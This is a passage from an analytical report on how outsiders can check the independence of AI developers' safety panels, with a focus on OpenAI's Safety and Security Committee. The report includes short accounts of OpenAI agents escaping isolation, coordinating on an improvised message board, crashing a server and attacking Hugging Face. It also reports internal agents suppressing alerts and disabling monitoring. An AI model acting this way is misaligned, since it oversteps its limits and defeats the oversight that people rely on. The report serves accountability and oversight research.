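The surgeons' study reaches a milder conclusion than the last row suggests. It reports that 88% of the 683 authors properly disclosed their significant interests, but that figure includes everyone who had none to disclose. Of the 165 who had significant interests, half declared nothing, and 37 of the rest omitted payments from a company. The figures for those 165 matter more to anyone checking a panel, because the danger is members who have ties and don't disclose them.

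Many of the undeclared amounts are small. In the pelvic mesh study, 121 authors received payments without declaring a conflict, and 54 of them received between $100 and $1,000, which might amount to a few dinners. A doctor may also leave out a payment that had nothing to do with the research. A mismatch is therefore evidence that a declaration is incomplete, but it isn't evidence that the guideline is biased.

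The payment records also have errors. Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025), in *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, had to use Google, LinkedIn and employers' websites to find some authors who did not turn up in the database at first. *Evaluation of Pharmaceutical Company Payments and Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, a Japanese study, found that 78% of the people who wrote six cancer guidelines had received money from drug companies. It notes that the data were typed in by hand and left out device makers and royalties, so the true figure could be higher.

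A declaration can also be complete when a member signs it but go out of date soon afterwards. In 2018 Charles Piller of the journal *Science* used Open Payments to trace payments to 107 doctors who had voted on US government panels about 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Over almost four years, 40 of the doctors received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and 26 of them received more than $100,000. Because the payments came after the votes, no check at the time of appointment could have found them.

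An adviser who expects paid work from a company later has a reason not to offend it. Later payments do not prove that anyone promised a reward, since companies want to work with leading specialists anyway. Meta's recruitment of its own advisers suggests that members of an AI panel could also come to expect such work. An outsider should therefore repeat the check two or three years after members leave.

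AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. If a developer pays a professor $80,000 for advice, perhaps only the developer, the professor and the university know. Doctors failed to disclose interests that anyone could look up, which suggests that AI advisers would leave out at least as many. But eight people on a prominent panel may fill in disclosure forms more carefully than a thousand conference speakers do.

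A public register can start without a law requiring it. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared doctors' declarations with Dollars for Docs, a list the newsroom ProPublica had compiled from figures published by seven drug companies. AI developers could likewise publish what they pay outside advisers, evaluators and academics, and someone else could combine the lists.

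### Comparing the panel with the people who could have served

Suppose half the qualified people have publicly criticized a developer, and its panel of eight includes none of them. If the developer had drawn names at random from a large pool, the chance of this would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If only a fifth of the qualified people had criticized it, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

| Critics' share of the pool | Chance of no critics among eight | Chance of at most one |
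|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | 81% |

The 0.4% is the chance of a panel without critics if the developer ignored past criticism when choosing members. It is easily mistaken for the chance that the developer chose this way, which also depends on how common screening is. Suppose one developer in twenty excludes all critics and the rest ignore past criticism. If half of the pool are critics, 93% of the panels without a critic come from developers that screen, but if a fifth are critics, only 24% do.

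Even a very unlikely result shows only that something kept critics off the panel. The developer may have avoided them, or they may have refused to join, as the mathematicians did when OpenAI wanted them for its own board of advisers. If two-thirds of the critics would decline an invitation and everyone else would accept, critics make up a quarter of the available people instead of half, and the chance of a panel with no critics rises from 0.4% to 10%.

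The choice of pool matters even more. In a hypothetical pool of 200 people who have published tests of dangerous AI capabilities, 100 have criticized the developer. If the developer says it was looking for "experience in technology risk", the pool grows by 800 people, of whom another 100 are critics. Critics now make up 200 of 1,000, and the chance of randomly drawing a panel with as few critics as the actual one rises from 0.4% to 17%.

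The panel's stated aim should determine which pool to compare it with. For a panel meant to judge tests of dangerous capabilities, the 200 are the fair comparison, because the wider pool mostly adds people who could not do the job. If the aim is vague, either pool is defensible and the comparison proves little. The outsider also has to decide in advance what counts as criticism, since one skeptical post is very different from a ten-year campaign.

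The count misses some qualified critics because they haven't criticized the company in public. A former employee may know the company's weaknesses well but have signed an agreement not to disparage it. Researchers who rely on the company for access to its models also have a reason to stay silent, though a weaker one. Their silence makes the pool look friendlier to the company than it is.

A single panel can also mislead because people tend to examine panels that already look suspicious. If ten developers each drew eight names at random from pools in which a fifth of the people were critics, the chance of at least one panel having no critics would be 84%. A journalist who found such a panel and reported the 17% chance of a single panel having no critics would be leaving out the other nine panels.

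The test is also easy to pass. A developer that expects it can appoint one critic and seven friendly members, and only the last column of the table would give reason for doubt. If half the pool are critics, a random panel of eight has at most one critic 3.5% of the time, but if a fifth are critics, such a panel is ordinary. This kind of comparison is most useful as a reason to ask the developer whom else it approached.

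### What the AI Safety Index records

Readers who don't want to check the records themselves can use a published rating. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The other five received a D- or lower.

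Three of the four indicators behind those grades concern whistleblowing. Only the fourth, on company structure and mandate, concerns boards, and the evidence the reviewers received for it contains little about who sits on them.

| Company | The index's entry on structure | Facts about control and membership that it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust of "five financially disinterested members" | The trust had three members at the time |
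| OpenAI | The Foundation controls the company and has a safety committee | Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board |
| Google DeepMind | "For-profit company (part of Google)" | Who sits on Alphabet's board, and its founders' votes |
| Meta | "For-profit company" | Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes |

The Future of Life Institute repeated the outdated description of Anthropic's trust from its summer 2025 edition in its winter and 2026 editions. The entry on xAI shows what checking records can add. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but kept describing itself as a benefit corporation in court until at least May 2025.

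The structure indicator's definition covers formal arrangements (legal status, ownership and "empowered governance bodies"), so a company could leave half of a trust's seats empty, or fill them with the chief executive's friends, without changing its entry. A reviewer who knew about the vacancies might lower the grade anyway, but reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did.

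The index has two indicators for whistleblowing. One scores the written policy on 29 points, and the other covers what happened to people who spoke up. Reviewers concluded that the record fell short of the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The index has no such pair of indicators for boards. A table on safety frameworks lists the bodies that oversee releases and their powers, such as the OpenAI committee's power to reverse a decision, but gives no information about their members.

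The Future of Life Institute says it relies on what companies disclose, cannot verify their claims, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies completed its survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also pointed out. These limits explain why the index cannot report on a board's private discussions, but not why it leaves out directors' names, which several of these companies publish. The survey already asks about outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence, so asking the same about directors and trustees would be a small change.

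The procedure also applies to the seven reviewers, whom the institute chose for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, and two people from Encode signed Not For Private Gain's critical report on OpenAI. The tie is not financial, and she may well grade OpenAI fairly. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot compare her grades with the other reviewers'.

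## Checking a panel by what it does

Two safety committees can behave very differently even if their members have the same jobs, degrees and shareholdings. One might ask for a missing test result and delay a release until it arrives, while the other approves whatever managers send. Checking only the members' records would give both committees the same rating.

| Conduct | When it is good evidence | What else could explain its absence |
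|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | The member gave reasons at the time | Managers changed the proposal before the vote |
| Delayed or changed decisions | Managers had planned something else | The proposals were sound |
| Advice accepted or refused, with reasons | Some of the accepted advice cost the company money or time | The advice is confidential |
| Questions to staff | The questions led to new tests or documents | The reports had already answered them |
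| Resignations | The member explained the reason in public | Members thought they could do more good by staying |
| Own staff, budget and access | The panel controls them | The panel has little work to do |

A panel's conduct is good evidence of independence if a docile panel would be unlikely to do the same. Any panel can meet four times a year, but a docile one would probably not block a product that the chief executive had already announced. Resignations, such as those at Axon, are strong evidence for the same reason, though they come too late to improve the panel.

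A panel can do little without staff, budget and access. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, testified that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. A director in that position may approve a release only because she has seen nothing against it.

### Two formal delays at OpenAI

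Most of what outsiders know about the conduct of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had held up models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

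Kolter's testimony is encouraging. He said under oath that the committee had asked for delays, which can cost a company money. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because managers who expect the committee to ask for a missing test have a reason to run it beforehand.

All of this could be true without the committee being a serious check. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could have been two days to finish a document or two months to repair a safeguard. The number of reviews is also not public. Two formal requests would be one in five if the committee had reviewed ten models, and one in twenty-five if it had reviewed fifty. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it never asked for anything they minded giving. OpenAI also stood to gain from the testimony, since Musk was arguing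 that Altman's return had weakened the nonprofit's control.

The testimony shows that the committee does act. To show how demanding it is, OpenAI would have to publish the length of each delay, the reason for it and what changed before the release. The reasons would be especially useful because the company's charter ties safety decisions to OpenAI's mission. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) extends that rule to "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members. Minutes showing that a member argued for a release because a competitor was about to launch would be evidence of a breach.

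### Who works for the committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so how much it can do depends heavily on who helps them. As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the agreement governing this support is not public.

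At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research staff, so the committee could still have an analyst or lawyer working for it, and OpenAI may have assigned people to the committee without announcing this.

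If the committee has no staff of its own, it has to rely on the company's safety teams to help check their own work. *OpenAI Report Card* states that OpenAI dissolved one of those teams, Preparedness, which studied dangerous capabilities, just before the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano's appointment gave the committee a second member who can read a technical report critically, but he cannot do the work of a staff.

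### The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after about two months of warning signs. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on press coverage and OpenAI's reports. The questions are the author's.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Question about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that were supposed to be isolated use an improvised message board | Did anyone tell the committee once staff noticed? |
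| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it is not required | Did such advice have to go to the committee? |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes cyber tests | Could the committee have objected to the restart? |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack | When did the committee find out? |

In September, Not For Private Gain could not say whether the SSC had played any part in these events or had been told about the earlier escapes. If the SSC knew about the escapes and accepted the restart, it made a serious mistake. If it didn't know, its members may have been diligent but ineffective because managers had not sent them the information they needed.

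The committee may also have looked mainly at releases. Its mandate covers developing models as well as deploying them, but the delays Kolter described occurred before a final review. A committee that sees a model only at final review cannot prevent damage during testing, however independent its members are.

After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. The SSC was an obvious choice because its members owe their duty to the mission. But a full investigation would also have to cover whether the committee should have acted earlier, which its members cannot judge impartially. An outside investigator could report on that question to the attorneys general.

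Later disclosures gave the committee more to examine. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. Such an account can help outsiders judge the company, but to judge the committee they need to know what it asked for and how managers responded.

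A letter from three former employees offers another way to observe the committee. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026, reportedly over how they shared information with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC and two other bodies, they denied going beyond their jobs. They wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to keep its promise of broad access for outside assessors.

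The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the committee may have good reasons not to discuss personnel matters in public. But outsiders know exactly what warning this committee received, which is rare. It would help to know whether the committee interviewed other employees, and whether it asked managers for clearer rules on working with outsiders.

### What silence can show

Most panels have no public record of objections. This is more suspicious the more often a good panel would object and the more decisions the panel has faced. If a panel has a chance *p* of objecting to each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it never objects in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

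| Chance of objecting to a decision | No objection in 10 decisions | No objection in 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

A panel that would object to one decision in ten has about a one-in-three chance of not objecting to any of ten decisions, so a short run without objections is weak evidence that it never will. Thirty decisions without an objection would be surprising for such a panel, but not for one that objects to one decision in twenty.

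The calculation assumes that every objection appears in the record, but a member may call a manager before the meeting, and the manager may fix the problem or withdraw the proposal. Suppose the panel objects to 10% of decisions but settles four out of five of these disputes before the vote. Only 2% of decisions then produce a recorded objection, and the chance of finding no recorded objections in thirty decisions rises from 4% to 55%.

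What an outsider should conclude from a panel's lack of recorded objections depends heavily on how many disputes end before the vote. Suppose he initially thinks the panel is equally likely to be active, objecting to 10% of decisions, or passive, never objecting. After thirty decisions with no recorded objection, he should put the chance that it is active at 4% if every objection is recorded, but at 35% if four out of five disputes end before the vote.

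Managers may also learn what the panel will reject and stop proposing it. A very effective panel and a useless one can then have the same voting record. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to compare the first version of each proposal with the final one and find out who asked for the changes.

### Research on directors who dissent

Votes seem to capture only a small part of what directors do. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time, but they asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took initiative on about as many. In 63% of the meetings, the board did at least one of these things or did not vote as the chief executive wanted.

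At a disagreement rate of 2.5%, a board has a 47% chance of going thirty decisions without a disagreement. The requests for information resemble the informal delays Kolter described, which supports the favorable view of his testimony. But the Israeli boards were deciding ordinary business matters, so their rate is not a standard for a committee that reviews dangerous models.

Listed companies in China must disclose when independent directors dissent, so researchers can study individual votes. Open dissent is rare. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Jiang, Wan and Zhao examined votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors who sat on the same board and faced the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain who dissented. Directors with more reason to care about their reputations were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later received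 more seats on other boards and were less likely to face sanctions from regulators.

Ma and Khanna, also using Chinese data, found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016) that directors tended to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board, or in the last 60 days before their own or the chair's departure. This fits the research on co-opted boards, since directors seem to find it easier to object once the person who chose them has gone.

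Together these studies suggest that the timing of objections matters as much as their number. An objection is better evidence of independence when the member has two years left to serve under the chief executive who recommended her than when she is in her final month. Directors also have a selfish reason to dissent, because a recorded objection lowers their risk of sanctions if the company later gets into trouble, though such an objection may still be correct.

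An AI developer could not copy the Chinese rule unchanged, because a published objection might describe a weakness that attackers could use. It could instead publish the number of objections each year and release the details of each one after fixing the problem. Publication would probably push some disputes into private conversations, so the figures should also include proposals that managers withdrew and requests for information.

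### Who could do the checking

The public cannot read a committee's minutes, but some outsiders can ask for them or already work inside the companies.

| Checker | Does the mandate reach board composition? | What protects the checker's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yes, through their agreements with OpenAI | Voters elect them, and OpenAI does not pay them |
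| Auditors under state law | Only if the law or the developer's own framework covers it | Depends on who hires, pays and can replace them |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Rules on conflicts of interest, but OpenAI controls access |

The attorneys general have the broadest mandate. Besides enforcing their agreements with OpenAI, they meet regularly with the company's leaders, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They are not entirely neutral, because their own offices negotiated the arrangement they are judging, and a popular lawsuit can help an elected official.

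California has not had easy access to information, despite its legal authority. In his November complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and the company, Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident, had published a technical report and an independent report, and would continue to work constructively with his office.

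IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations and that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents that Bonta cites as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The lawsuit could matter more for the evidence it uncovers. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the state can seek the SSC's records, although OpenAI may resist handing them over.

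Auditors could run such checks routinely instead of waiting for a disaster. Illinois's SB 315 provides for safety audits, and OpenAI has asked California's governor to add independent audits to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. An audit of technical safeguards would not show whether a committee's members are independent, and an audit of a developer's own safety framework would cover the committee only as far as the framework describes it.

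Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, since April 2025, before the restructuring. The text did not reflect that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop a release. OpenAI promised a revision in August. A separate framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. An auditor could therefore find that OpenAI had followed its framework without learning whether the people in charge had exercised any judgment.

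An auditor whom the developer chooses, pays and can replace has the same reason to be tactful as a panel member in that position. A public body could assign auditors to developers from a list of qualified firms, set their fees and receive the reports directly. That body would need enough expertise to recognize a poor audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that began in November gives them less. In Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms show large differences:

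| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

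None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, let alone who sits on the SSC. The closest is a second assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027. It would cover how test results inform release decisions, and could show whether the committee saw a bad result in time.

Access to employees is the main dispute. Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor would need such conversations to find out whether managers had hidden a problem from the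 committee.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since internal messages contain private matters and other companies' secrets. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it separately. But Apollo also obtained a useful protection, the right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions.

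The protocols in OpenAI's announcement cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, to protect the assessors' independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and selects the staff they may question. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the criticism rests on terms that the company and the assessors published. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a sign of independence, although Goodfire might hope for another offer.

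Even with full access, an evaluator can miss a great deal in only a week. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI and spent six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### How a panel could stage its conduct

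Once outsiders count objections, companies and panels have a reason to produce them. Suppose managers want to release a model on 1 June. They propose 1 May, the committee asks for another month of testing, and the company announces that its overseers delayed the launch. The minutes record the request and the delay, but the model comes out when managers had planned. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with either of the delays Kolter described, and a dated internal schedule could rule it out.

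Figures on a panel's advice are just as easy to inflate. A company that accepts eighteen recommendations about the wording of warnings but refuses two about postponing a product can report that it accepted 90%. A panel can also ask dozens of questions it already knows the answers to. Even a panel's budget can mislead if it funds staff who report to the chief executive.

Resignations are harder to stage, but a company can keep members from explaining them. A departing member who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may give "other commitments" as the reason. The company should therefore let members explain their resignations publicly, as long as they don't reveal technical secrets.

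Before they hear from the panel, managers could include in each proposal a planned date, the tests already completed and their own recommendation. A reviewer could then count only the changes that managers had not already intended to make.

The reviewer, not the company, should also choose which decisions to examine. Suppose a committee made thirty decisions, three of them bad. A reviewer who picks five at random has a 43% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and a reviewer who picks ten has a 72% chance. If the company picks the ten, it could leave out all three bad decisions.

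A tougher test would be to slip a deliberately flawed safety report in among the real ones and see whether anyone notices, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons. An advisory panel could agree to this in advance without knowing the date. The test would be more awkward for a board committee, because directors have legal duties and must be able to trust official papers. A committee could avoid this problem with a separate exercise in which members know that the case is invented but not where the error is, though they would probably read more carefully than usual.
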